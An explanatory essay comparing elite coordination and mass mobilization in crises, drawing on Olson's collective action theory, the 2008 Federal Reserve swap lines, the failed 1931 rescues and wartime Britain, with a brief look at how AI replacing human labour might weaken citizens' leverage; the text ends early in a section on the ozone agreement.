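# Elite coordination and mass mobilization in historical crises, and what advanced AI would change

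## Two ways societies have met crises

Societies have met large crises in two broad ways: through joint action by a few people who already hold the means to act, and through the service, money and consent of millions. The US Federal Reserve's response to a worldwide shortage of dollars at banks in 2008 is an example of the first. According to the transcript in *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008), 44 Federal Reserve officials joined a call at nine that morning, and the ten who had a vote raised the limit on dollar lending to nine foreign central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. They planned to announce the change at ten. Britain's mobilization in the Second World War is an example of the second. In the summer of 1942, it had about 4.08 million people in its armed forces and another 3.98 million working for the departments that supplied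 them. The government wanted many more, but according to *Manpower*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, the extra men and women "simply did not exist".

The Federal Reserve's call is a case of elite coordination, which is joint action by a small number of officials, experts or firms who already hold the means to act. "Elite" refers to position, not merit. The participants may belong to several institutions. Nine days after the call, for example, the Federal Reserve and other central banks cut interest rates together and reported "continuous close consultation" in a joint text, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008). Mass mobilization is a response that works only if very large numbers of people serve, work, pay, comply or refuse. A measure that would have succeeded without mass participation does not count, even if millions applaud it.

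Both forms draw on latent capacity, which is a group's ability to act together, or to refuse together, whether or not it is using that ability. Railway workers who could halt a country's trains have this capacity even in a year without strikes. It can affect events without being used, since a government that knows about it may settle a wage dispute early. Unused capacity is much harder to establish than used capacity, because there is no strike on record to show it. If no strike took place, the workers may have been content or afraid, or perhaps nobody could have organized them. Evidence for unused capacity has to come from elsewhere, such as occasions when a similar group did act, or the jobs, votes and organizations that the group held.

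### Why small groups organize more easily

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even if all of them would gain and all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had taken for granted that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest.

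Olson's reasoning depends on the idea of a public or collective good, which nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defence is the usual example. Olson started from a market with many small producers. They would all like a higher price, and they could get one if they all produced less. But a single producer who cuts output loses sales and barely moves the price, so each goes on producing and the price falls. A member of a large association is in the same position, because one person's dues make no visible difference to what the association achieves, and members enjoy the result whether or not they pay.

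Olson argued that the prospect of an association collapsing if nobody pays does not give a sensible member of a large group a reason to pay, because one person's withdrawal goes unnoticed and so does not lead anyone else to withdraw. He took the nation state as the hardest test of his view, since a state can appeal to patriotism and a shared culture, and provides the law and order that nearly everyone needs. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history had been able to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

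Some groups do provide themselves with collective goods unaided, and Olson worked out when. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the total cost. That member gains by paying for everything alone if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

Suppose a sea wall would cost £1 million and save a town £10 million in flood damage, so that C / V is one tenth. A harbour company that owns a quarter of the property at risk would save £2.5 million, so it will build the wall and come out £1.5 million ahead, even though its neighbours pay nothing. If a thousand households instead own equal shares of all the property at risk, each would save only £10,000, so none will build the wall and the town will miss out on a net gain of £9 million.

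Even the harbour company will build too low a wall. It adds height only as long as each extra pound spent saves the company at least a pound, which means saving the town at least four. The town as a whole would benefit from a higher wall, up to the point where an extra pound spent saved only a pound in total. The smaller owners will not add to the wall, because they already have more protection than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the burden in alliances such as NATO.

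He sorted groups accordingly. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost, and the good will probably appear without any organization. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. Twenty equal owners behind the sea wall would be an intermediate group. Each saves £500,000, so any three could split the cost and profit, but each could also hold back in the hope that three others will pay. Olson thought theory could not settle what such a group would do. A "latent" group is so large that no member's contribution perceptibly affects any other member. The dividing line between intermediate and latent groups is whether members can notice each other's contributions, and size matters mainly because contributions tend to go unnoticed in a large group.

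As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and so does the chance that a few members will find it worthwhile to act for everyone. The cost of finding people, bargaining with them and running an organization also rises. The philosopher David Hume noticed part of this in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Olson quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project fails without him, but a thousand people can't agree to do it because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

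In Olson's account, a latent group acts when its members face a "selective incentive", a penalty or reward that each person receives according to whether they contributed. The incentive has to outweigh the person's share of the burden. Examples include prison for refusing military service and a benefit open only to paid-up union members. Olson called a large group that such incentives have brought into action a "mobilized" latent group. The term latent capacity is broader than his use of "latent" because it also covers small groups. A central bank's committee has a latent capacity between its meetings, but it is too small to be a latent group in Olson's sense.

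One of Olson's critics suggested that a large organization could get around the problem by asking its members for pledges and going ahead only if nearly everyone signed. Olson replied that a member who expects the others to sign still has no reason to sign unless the rule requires unanimity, in which case any member can hold out for a bribe. His reply is more convincing for rational, purely self-interested members than for people who dislike letting others down. Olson granted that social pressure and the wish for respect can also motivate people, especially when they know one another.

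Britain's war effort drew on both compulsion and voluntary work. Conscription filled the armed forces, but *Manpower* also counts at least a million women doing voluntary unpaid work, and describes people who gave odd evenings to factories or spent their holidays at harvest camps. Olson's theory, in which nobody in a large group contributes without a penalty or a private reward, does not easily explain those women. He had limited his claims mainly to organizations with an economic purpose and thought his theory of little use for studying charities or churches, and a country at war has features of both kinds of organization. His argument is therefore best read as a claim that a state cannot rely on people to contribute without penalties or rewards, even though some will.

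His direct evidence for the advantage of small groups is also modest. He cites a study by John James in which the subgroups of a large bank that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14, and an experiment by A. Paul Hare in which groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve. But the bank may have given its decisions to small committees, in which case their size did not cause the action. Hare's groups were also far smaller than a nation, so his results may not apply to one.

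The officials on the 2008 call also differ from the members of Olson's small groups. Olson's members weigh what they would personally gain against what they would have to give up, whereas officials draw salaries and use legal powers. Olson did allow that a group already organized for one purpose does not have to organize again for another. This describes central banks well, because their staff, legal authority and telephone lines were in place before the crisis. Much of the speed of elite coordination comes from this earlier work, and without it a small group may be as helpless as a large one.

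### What large numbers contribute

Large groups are hard to organize, so governments usually turn to them only for things they cannot get elsewhere, most clearly service and labour. Conscripting men for the British forces left too few people to make munitions and drive trains, jobs that only people could do at the time. The UK Parliament's *National Service Act 1941* explains that the state therefore extended conscription to women, beginning with childless widows and unmarried women between twenty and thirty.

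Money is different because it can come from a few sources. A government that taxes wages depends on millions of people to keep working and declare what they earn, while one funded by a few large firms or a foreign loan depends on far fewer people for the same sum. The expense of a crisis therefore doesn't show that the government needed the public to meet it.

Everyday compliance is easier to overlook because each act is so small. When the United States rationed sugar in the spring of 1942, families registered at their local school, and every person, including children, received a ration book. NCpedia's *Sugar Rationing* puts the number of books at 123 million. The allowance was 26 pounds a year, about half of what an average person had used in 1941, according to the National Park Service's *Sugar*. Families also had to declare how much sugar they already had at home, and officials removed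 stamps to match. The stamps were a selective incentive in Olson's terms, because nobody could legally buy sugar without one. But officials could hardly have searched every kitchen, so the declarations depended on people's honesty at a time when, according to the National Park Service, rumours held that sugar was plentiful and rationing unnecessary.

Refusal is the opposite of the other three, because people stop working, paying or obeying. It can itself be a contribution when the crisis is something the government is doing. Strikes and boycotts face the difficulty Olson described, since strikers lose wages while those who stay at work share in whatever the strike wins. Refusal is easier in one respect, because a strike by a minority of the workforce can succeed if the rest of production depends on their jobs. But a strike of any size fails if the employer can do without the strikers.

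*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies that last point to artificial intelligence. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour, strikes lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. This is a forecast based on a proposed mechanism. The paper notes that the effect of dependence on human labour is hard to see because nobody has observed its absence. For the same reason, nobody has observed how much would be lost without it. Past crises offer a partial check, because governments have needed their populations to very different degrees.

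### Three questions for each crisis

To compare crises as unlike as a bank panic and a world war, it helps to ask the same things of each.

- Who had to act? These are the required cooperators, the people without whose active help a given measure would fail.
- Who could have stopped it? These are the blockers, who can stop a measure by vote, law, strike or disobedience.
- Could anyone or anything have replaced the people needed?

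The answers to the first two questions only partly overlap. People whose cooperation is required can always block a measure by withholding it, but a court or a parliament may be able to forbid a measure it has no part in carrying out. The number of people whose cooperation is required also matters. Each member of a ten-person committee knows what a "no" would mean. A few hundred thousand munitions workers could together have stopped a great deal in 1942, but since one worker alone could stop nothing, they would first have had to solve Olson's problem.

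A group can be irreplaceable even when each of its members can be replaced. The Federal Reserve's committee had alternate members, so losing one voter would not have prevented the decision, but no other institution could create dollars. In Britain, women took over men's jobs across a wide range of work, freeing the men for the armed forces. Almost any one worker could be replaced this way, but the workforce as a whole could not, and by the summer of 1943 the country had no reserve of workers left. New machinery can change whether a group can be replaced without changing any individual's skills.

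Most real crises mix the two forms. On the 2008 call, the officials also discussed a new power to pay interest on the reserves that banks keep with the central bank, but this depended on a rescue bill that Congress had not yet voted on. Britain's mobilization also had a very small group at the top. In late 1942 the armed services and war industries asked for 2.68 million more people over eighteen months. The War Cabinet, a committee of senior ministers, cut the figure to 1.58 million, and thousands of local employment exchanges then had to find the individual men and women, who had jobs to leave and families to consider. A mixed case is closer to one form or the other depending on which contribution ran short. Britain ran short of people, since the ministers settled their allocation between October and December but could not have produced the other 1.1 million by any decision.

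## Central banks in the crises of 1931 and 2008

In 2007, European banks ran short of dollars. This shortage differed from wartime Britain's shortage of workers because the Federal Reserve could create dollars at will. The banks had bought American mortgage securities and other dollar assets, largely with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. When American house prices fell and the securities lost value, lenders became reluctant to renew the loans. A European central bank could lend its own banks as many euros as they needed but, as Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* explains, it could lend only the dollars it held in its reserves.

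The dollar shortage soon reached New York. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) reports that European banks hurried to borrow in the American overnight market as soon as it opened. This drove up the interest rate that the Federal Reserve was trying to hold steady, and the rate dropped again in the afternoon, after the European business day ended. Some banks also sold mortgage securities to raise dollars, which pushed the prices of those securities down further. These effects gave the Federal Reserve a domestic reason to lend abroad.

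After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the shortage became a panic. William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, described it in the transcript *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008). He said lenders were refusing banks they believed to be sound because they doubted that anyone else would lend to those banks. Everyone would have gained if lending had resumed, but nobody wanted to go first. These lenders needed only an assurance that others would lend too, unlike Olson's small producers, who would hold back even if they knew that all the others would act. An institution with unlimited dollars could provide that assurance.

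### How a swap line works

A swap line is an agreement by which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for that bank's currency. Suppose a euro costs $1.40 and the European Central Bank (ECB) wants $1.4 billion for 90 days.

1. The Federal Reserve puts $1.4 billion into the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB puts €1 billion into an account it keeps for the Federal Reserve.
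2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, usually through an auction. It decides which banks may borrow and what security they must offer.
3. After 90 days, the banks repay the ECB, which returns the $1.4 billion and gets its €1 billion back. It also pays interest, which at 2 percent a year comes to $7 million.

The two central banks agree at the start to reverse the exchange at the same rate. If the euro has fallen to $1.25 by then, the ECB still owes $1.4 billion, so the Federal Reserve loses nothing. The Federal Reserve would lose money only if the ECB defaulted and left it holding euros worth $1.25 billion. If one of the borrowing banks fails, the ECB takes the loss.

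This design spared the Federal Reserve from lending to foreign banks directly, an option its officials had considered. They would have had to judge the health of banks they hardly knew and the value of unfamiliar securities in other currencies. Foreign central banks already had that knowledge, so their cooperation was also required. The ECB did not entirely welcome the role. According to Sheets and colleagues, it first presented itself as merely passing dollars along to help with an American problem, and it gave all its earnings from the dollar auctions to the Federal Reserve.

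### From $20 billion to unlimited lending

When the Federal Reserve's committee first discussed a swap line in December 2007, the main alternative was to tell other countries to spend their own dollar reserves, which they held for emergencies. Some officials also feared that help would make foreign central banks careless, or that the announcement would alarm the markets. The following year, reserves proved inadequate for the euro area, whose central banks held about $200 billion in foreign currency, while the ECB eventually drew more than $310 billion through its swap line. Countries with larger reserves would have had to sell American bonds during a panic. Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, pointed out in 2009 that such sales only move existing dollars around, while a swap adds new ones.

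Sheets and colleagues date the main steps of the programme as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2007 | The committee approves $20 billion for the ECB, followed within days by $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman fails, with the two limits at $55 billion and $12 billion |
| 18 September | The central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada join |
| 24 September | Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark join |
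| 29 September | The combined limit rises to $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | The Federal Reserve removes the limits for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan |
| Late October | New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore join |
| Mid-December | Loans outstanding peak at more than $580 billion |
| 1 February 2010 | The Federal Reserve closes the lines |

Some of these steps needed fewer people than the ten who voted on the September call. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the committee gave a subcommittee the power to open and enlarge swap lines. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*, members had an oral understanding that this power covered only the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, and that lines for other economies would need a vote of the full committee.

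Lending grew from $62 billion in mid-September to $500 billion by the end of October. Besides making more money available, removing the limits probably helped by taking away banks' need to hurry. A bank that knows the supply is fixed has reason to borrow early, before others use it up.

Another joint measure, an interest rate cut on 8 October, drew more attention at the time. The central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada and Sweden each cut their main rate by half a percentage point. Switzerland also cut its rate, and the Bank of Japan publicly endorsed the move. *Bankers' Trust*, a study of personal relations among central bankers, describes this as the first coordinated rate cut in history and judges that it did little to calm markets. Each participant could have cut its rate alone, but the European central banks could not create dollars, so they depended on coordination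 far more for the swap lines than for the rate cut.

### What Congress refused and what it supplied

On the afternoon of 29 September, a few hours after the Federal Reserve's call, the House of Representatives voted 228 to 205 to reject a bill that would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on banks' troubled assets. The president, the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the leaders of both parties in the House had supported the bill. But constituents had flooded members with calls and messages, most of them hostile, and an election was five weeks away. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 members in close races, 30 of whom had voted no. The other members split almost evenly, 197 for and 198 against. Members in close races may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fear of the voters mattered.

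Voters therefore blocked the rescue bill through representatives who could lose their seats. They had no such power over the swap lines. The Federal Reserve more than doubled its lending limit that morning without asking Congress, and few people outside finance had heard of the programme.

The House blocked the bill for four days. American share prices fell by about 7 percent on the day of the first vote. The Senate passed an amended bill by 74 votes to 25 on 1 October, and the House accepted it by 263 to 171 on 3 October. The amendments added tax cuts and raised the limit on insured bank deposits, so members who changed sides could cite reasons other than helping the banks.

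The new law let the Federal Reserve pay banks interest on their reserves, a power it needed for the next stage of the swap programme. The dollars it lends end up in banks' reserves at the central bank. Banks with more reserves than they need offer them to one another, and the overnight interest rate falls. For the first year of the crisis, the Federal Reserve had offset its lending by selling government bonds. In September the Treasury began to help by borrowing extra money and leaving it on deposit, but the legal ceiling on government debt limited how long that could continue. Paying interest on reserves gave banks less reason to lend them out cheaply. The Federal Reserve began to do so on 9 October, and four days later it started to remove the limits on the swap lines.

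Sheets and colleagues think the earlier lack of this power limited the size of the lines. If they are right, the largest stage of the programme depended partly on a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve could still have created the dollars without this power, but it would have lost control of its interest rate. That might have been tolerable by December, when it cut the rate almost to zero anyway, but in October it would have amounted to a large and unplanned cut. The new power was also less effective than officials had hoped, as the overnight rate stayed below their target for the rest of October.

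Congress also provided capital for banks. Swap lines could not do this, because a loan helps a bank that can't borrow but does not replace money it has lost. The Treasury set aside $250 billion of the rescue fund to buy shares in banks, and nine large banks agreed to take half of it. Only Congress could authorize spending of that kind, and it had to do so in public.

### Who received dollars, and on what authority

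The first ten swap partners were all rich economies that the Federal Reserve had dealt with for decades. In late October, the committee considered requests from four emerging economies: Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Nathan Sheets, then the Federal Reserve's head of international finance, proposed $30 billion for each and gave three criteria: the country had to be large or financially important; its own policies had to be sound, so that its troubles came mainly from abroad; and a swap line had to be likely to help.

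The four received stricter terms than the rich economies did. They could draw only $5 billion at a time, each time with the subcommittee's approval, and had to announce it publicly. If they failed to repay, the Federal Reserve could seize other assets they kept in New York. Eric Rosengren of the Boston bank pointed out that a country about to default could withdraw those assets first, and Sheets conceded the point.

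Iceland failed the third criterion. Its central bank had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, or 5 to 10 percent of the country's annual output, while the country's banks owed about $170 billion. Sheets told the committee that so small a loan could not restore confidence in banks of that size. A large enough loan would have been several times Iceland's annual output.

*Bankers' Trust* counts seven refusals: Iceland, Chile, the Dominican Republic, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. India is the hardest case to explain by size, since its economy was about as large as Mexico's. Sheets's reason was that its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. The book argues that personal ties between governors explain part of the pattern, and the transcript offers some support. Guillermo Ortiz, the long-serving governor of the Bank of Mexico, had made his case in person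 and promised to use his own reserves first. Richard Fisher of the Dallas bank, who had spent four years negotiating trade with the four countries that received lines, spoke in favor of each. These ties may have helped, but Mexico also met the stated criteria, and Chile received nothing even though Fisher had spoken in its favor too.

The chairman, Ben Bernanke, also consulted the Treasury secretary and the secretary of state, who agreed that these were the right four countries and advised against adding more, partly on diplomatic grounds. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia bank doubted that the committee was using the right criteria if it had to ask the State Department which countries could have a line, but the vote was unanimous. Donald Kohn, then the vice-chairman, later said that the programme had put the committee in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies.

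The committee's legal power to do any of this is disputed. Perry argues in *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (*The Columbia Law Review*, 2020) that it had no such power. The Federal Reserve relies on Section 14 of its founding act, which governs its trading in financial markets and does not mention swaps with foreign central banks. It adopted this reading in the 1960s, when it used swaps to protect American gold reserves. In its defence, it says that Congress has known about the swaps since 1962 and has never acted to stop them. Perry replies that Congress has not approved the swaps in their modern form and should either authorize them openly or have the Federal Reserve treat them as emergency lending, which has stricter disclosure rules.

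Congress's silence on the swap lines is weak evidence of approval, since many legislators may dislike a practice but lack the time or votes to end it. Congress could have blocked the swap lines but did not. Legislators would have needed to understand the programme to object, and even its managers could not fully trace where the dollars went. At a hearing in July 2009, Representative Alan Grayson asked who had received the dollars, and Bernanke said he did not know because the foreign central banks had chosen the borrowers.

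### Evidence that the lines worked

The much-cited, favourable assessment by Sheets and colleagues was written by three men who took part in the response. Sheets was judging a proposal he had presented, and the other two had worked at the Treasury. The three men point out that borrowing fell in 2009 almost as fast as it had risen, as one would expect of emergency loans priced slightly above the normal market rate, and that every borrower repaid with interest. Both facts show that the loans were safe, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the loans.

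Some of the independent studies they cite reach more qualified conclusions. William Allen and Richhild Moessner concluded in 2010 that the swap lines were very effective, but found that the extra cost of borrowing dollars fell substantially only after the Federal Reserve announced unlimited lending on 13 October 2008. It is hard to tell how much of that fall the lending caused, because the US government announced the next day that it would guarantee new bank debt and buy shares in banks, and either measure could have made lenders less afraid. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that the cost of insuring against default fell in all four emerging economies when they received swap lines. But it had begun to fall earlier, and it also fell, by a smaller amount, in countries without a line.

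South Korea provides better evidence, because its central bank lent dollars from two sources during the same crisis. Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim found that its loans eased the dollar shortage when funded by the swap line, but not when funded by its own reserves. They argue that lending out reserves leaves a country with less to cover its other foreign debts, so it may frighten investors as much as it reassures them. Korea drew just over $16 billion from its swap line, and Mexico drew $3.2 billion. Brazil and Singapore drew nothing, so any benefit to them came from the announcement alone.

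When the Federal Reserve made its dollar swap lines half a percentage point cheaper in 2011, the cost of borrowing dollars abroad fell by the same amount and European institutions bought more US government bonds, according to research by Ricardo Reis that Brookings describes. Together, the studies make it likely that the lines relieved the dollar shortage. It is much harder to establish whether they also prevented a second Great Depression, as their admirers believe, and the nearest comparison is 1931.

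### The failed rescues of 1931

On 11 May 1931, the Austrian government revealed that the Creditanstalt, by far the country's largest bank, had lost 140 million schillings, more than its share capital. Depositors and foreign lenders rushed to withdraw their money. Because Austria's currency was tied to gold, they could exchange their schillings at the central bank for gold or foreign currency until its reserves ran out. Like European banks in 2008, Austria urgently needed a kind of money that its own central bank could not create.

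Austria asked for help through the Bank for International Settlements, which governments had set up a year earlier to handle German war reparations and bring central banks together. Arranging a loan of 100 million schillings, or about $14 million, took until the end of May, and Austria had spent the money by 5 June. A second loan stalled because France wanted Austria to give up a planned customs union with Germany, which the French saw as a step towards uniting the two countries. The Austrian government refused. On 16 June, the Bank of England lent Austria 150 million schillings on its own, at first for only a week.

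By then the panic had spread to Germany. On 20 June, the American president, Herbert Hoover, proposed that governments suspend all payments of war debts and reparations for a year. France, which was due to receive more in reparations than anyone else, took until 6 July to agree. In late June, the central banks of Britain, France and the United States, together with the Bank for International Settlements, lent $100 million to Germany's central bank, which used it up in less than two weeks. Its president, Hans Luther, flew to London and Paris to ask for far more and came home with nothing. On 13 July, one of Germany's biggest banks, the Danatbank, failed to open. The government temporarily closed all the banks and then restricted the movement of money out of the country.

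British banks had lent heavily in Germany and now could not get their money back, which made foreigners doubt London as well. The Bank of England obtained £50 million from the central banks of France and the United States at the start of August. The Labour government needed more, and American bankers wanted a credible plan to balance the budget before they lent. The cabinet split over a 10 percent cut in unemployment benefit and resigned on 24 August. A coalition under the same prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, adopted the cuts and received another £80 million from New York and Paris.

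The cuts included naval pay. Officers lost roughly a tenth, but many ordinary seamen stood to lose a quarter, from four shillings a day to three. On 15 September, the crews of several warships at Invergordon in Scotland refused to put to sea. They were mostly orderly, and the protest ended the next day after the navy promised to look into cases of hardship. The government soon limited the cut to a tenth. But news of a mutiny in the Royal Navy had already spread around the world, withdrawals from London accelerated, and on 21 September Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold.

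The sailors did not cause the crisis. The Bank of England had been losing reserves since July, and had already spent most of the £130 million it and the government had borrowed. Without the protest, the pound might have stayed on gold a little longer. Invergordon shows that the rescue depended on more than loans from bankers and cuts announced by ministers, because sailors, teachers and the unemployed also had to put up with the cuts. The foreign central banks that borrowed dollars in 2008 did not have to promise any such cuts.

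### Eichengreen's explanation

In *Golden Fetters* (1992), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen explains why central banks managed such crises before 1914 but failed to do so in 1931. In his account, investors before 1914 trusted governments to defend the gold standard even if jobs were lost, because few workers could vote and trade unions were weak. When one central bank ran short of gold, others also lent it some. After the First World War, workers had votes and parties of their own, so investors could no longer assume that governments would put the gold standard ahead of jobs. Countries therefore needed each other's help more than before, but Eichengreen argues that domestic politics, quarrels over war debts and reparations, and conflicting beliefs about how money and the economy worked hindered cooperation.

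Quarrels between governments explain the Austrian case well. France objected to the customs union for reasons unrelated to banking, and its objection delayed a loan that Austria needed within days. The same hostility slowed the response to Germany's crisis. It cannot explain why Britain left the gold standard, because Britain received a good deal of cooperation, including two loans from France that summer. Domestic politics is a more convincing explanation for Britain. The loans depended on spending cuts, and the cabinet's split and the sailors' protest gave investors reason to doubt that any government could carry them out.

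The role of shared beliefs is harder to test. *Bankers’ Trust* notes that most central bankers today have trained as economists, while their predecessors knew little economics. Bernanke had made his academic reputation by studying the Great Depression. But central bankers still disagreed in 2008. In July of that year the ECB raised its interest rate because it was worried about inflation, and in the view of Sheets and colleagues it had in effect declared the crisis over. It still continued to borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve, because a swap line requires the two sides to agree on the terms of a loan but not on a theory of the crisis.

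A simpler explanation is that nobody could create gold. Each loan in 1931 used up reserves that the lender might soon need, while in 2008 the Federal Reserve could create the dollars it lent. This must explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The United States and France together held more than half of the world's monetary gold in 1931 and could have lent far more than they did, but their politics determined how much they would risk.

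Larger loans might still have failed in Austria, because the Creditanstalt had lost its capital and credit would not have replaced it. The Federal Reserve later applied similar reasoning to Iceland. Eichengreen's explanation is therefore better at showing why the loans came late and with conditions than whether prompt loans would have been enough. In Britain, a few central bankers acting together in 1931 might have preserved the gold standard, a policy that was doing harm. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that the countries that left the gold standard early in the 1930s recovered sooner, since they were free to cut interest rates.

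Central banks also had more freedom from their governments in 2008 than in 1931. Wang (2026) argues in *The Federal Reserve as the World’s Unofficial Central Bank* that, over a century of financial crises, decisions about lending abroad gradually moved from elected politicians and international organizations to the Federal Reserve, which could create money, had wide legal latitude and already worked with other central banks. The French government could hold up a loan to Vienna for diplomatic reasons in 1931, whereas the two secretaries whom Bernanke consulted in 2008 had no vote.

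### How voters reacted

Voters could not stop the swap lines, but they could react to the crisis at later elections. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examines more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, the far-right vote rose by about 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 10 to 13 percent of the vote. Governments lost seats, parliaments became more divided, and street protests became more common. The study did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, and most of the effects faded within ten years.

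These averages combine anger at rescues with anger at lost jobs and savings, so they do not show that voters were punishing governments for helping banks. Failing to rescue a bank can also do political damage. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, 2022) found that support for the Nazi party grew more in German cities more exposed to the collapse of the Danatbank. Across Germany, the party's vote share rose from 18 percent in 1930 to 37 percent in July 1932. British voters instead backed the governing coalition, which had cut benefits and left the gold standard, giving it 554 of the 615 seats in the House of Commons in October 1931.

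In the United States, some legislators accused the Federal Reserve of bailing out foreign banks. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a financial reform that barred emergency loans designed for a single firm and required the Treasury secretary to approve new emergency programmes. The act restricted the rescues that the public had noticed most but left the less familiar swap lines intact.

### How secure the swap lines are

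The Federal Reserve reopened several of the swap lines in May 2010, during the European debt crisis. In 2013 it made five of them permanent, with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. It reopened the other nine temporarily in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and lending reached $470 billion that May.

Confidence in the arrangement has weakened since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Foreign central bankers began to ask whether the Federal Reserve would still lend to them after Jerome Powell's term as chairman ended in May 2026. The economist Kenneth Rogoff told Reuters in January 2026 that he would not be surprised if the administration used the swap lines as leverage. Sheets, who had by then left the Federal Reserve, was more confident. He predicted to Ryser, in *Fed Firm On Swap Lines, If Independent*, that the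 lines would hold as long as the Federal Reserve stayed independent, and that the bank would "scream bloody murder" if anyone interfered with them.

Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, was one of the ten voting members who approved the emerging-market lines in October 2008. At his first congressional hearing as chairman, he criticized past bailouts but did not rule out intervening again (Williams 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*). The five permanent lines were still in place in October 2026. American self-interest is probably their best protection, because foreign banks that could not borrow dollars in a crisis would have to sell American assets. According to Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, there is no apparent reason for the Federal Reserve itself to want to end the lines.

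Political use may be a more immediate risk than closure. In October 2025, the Treasury announced a $20 billion swap line for Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, was a Trump ally facing a difficult election. The money came from a fund the Treasury controls, which earlier administrations had also used for foreign policy. According to *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers* (Bove, 2026), the United Arab Emirates then sought a line from the Federal Reserve itself, which a minister called "an elite matter" and not a bailout. The two sides had not reached a deal by mid-June 2026.

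Commentators disagree on whether such lending should expand. The Wall Street Journal's *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress’s Attention* (2026), an opinion article, describes swap lines as a cheap foreign-policy tool and calls for Congress to loosen the rules. Mazarei and Obstfeld (2026), in *Taking geopolitically motivated US swap lines too far would harm the dollar*, would leave geopolitical loans to the Treasury and keep the Federal Reserve's lending for financial stability. They think the laws and customs that have restrained political abuse may no longer be enough, and call for formal safeguards. Their concern complicates Perry's proposal. Treating swap lines as emergency lending would give them a firmer legal basis, but new lines would need the Treasury secretary's approval, so an administration could more easily use them as leverage in negotiations.

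The Treasury is already pressing the Federal Reserve to expand a related programme, which lends foreign central banks dollars against US government bonds. On 31 July 2026 the Treasury joined Japan in buying yen to support the currency. Two days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly urged the Federal Reserve to raise the programme's limit of $60 billion per borrower. Japan then announced plans to use the programme to pay for further yen purchases. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) opposes the increase because it would give a foreign government short-term control over how much the Federal Reserve lends.

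Other countries have begun to look for alternatives to the Federal Reserve's swap lines. Robert McCauley of Boston University proposed in 2025 that 14 central banks with large dollar holdings agree to lend to each other. But they would probably have to sell American bonds to raise the cash, which the swap lines were meant to prevent. China has built its own network, mostly for countries that need to shore up their reserves. The ECB plans to review its swap lines over the coming months, with the aim of wider use of the euro abroad (Koroes, 2026, *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*). But these networks can offer only euros, Chinese currency or dollars that already exist, so a European bank with large dollar debts would still depend on the Federal Reserve's policy committee.

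## The agreement to protect the ozone layer

The agreement to protect the ozone layer required companies to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a product worth a billion dollars a year, so it met more resistance than the 2008 swap lines, which every recipient central bank had wanted. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, filled foam insulation and cleaned electronic parts. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and later decided to end it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Different accounts credit this success to scientists, to the chemical company DuPont and to American shoppers.

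### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer begins roughly nine miles above the ground. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two, and it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. CFCs became popular because they are not poisonous and hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

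1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again.

Because the chlorine comes out unchanged, a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

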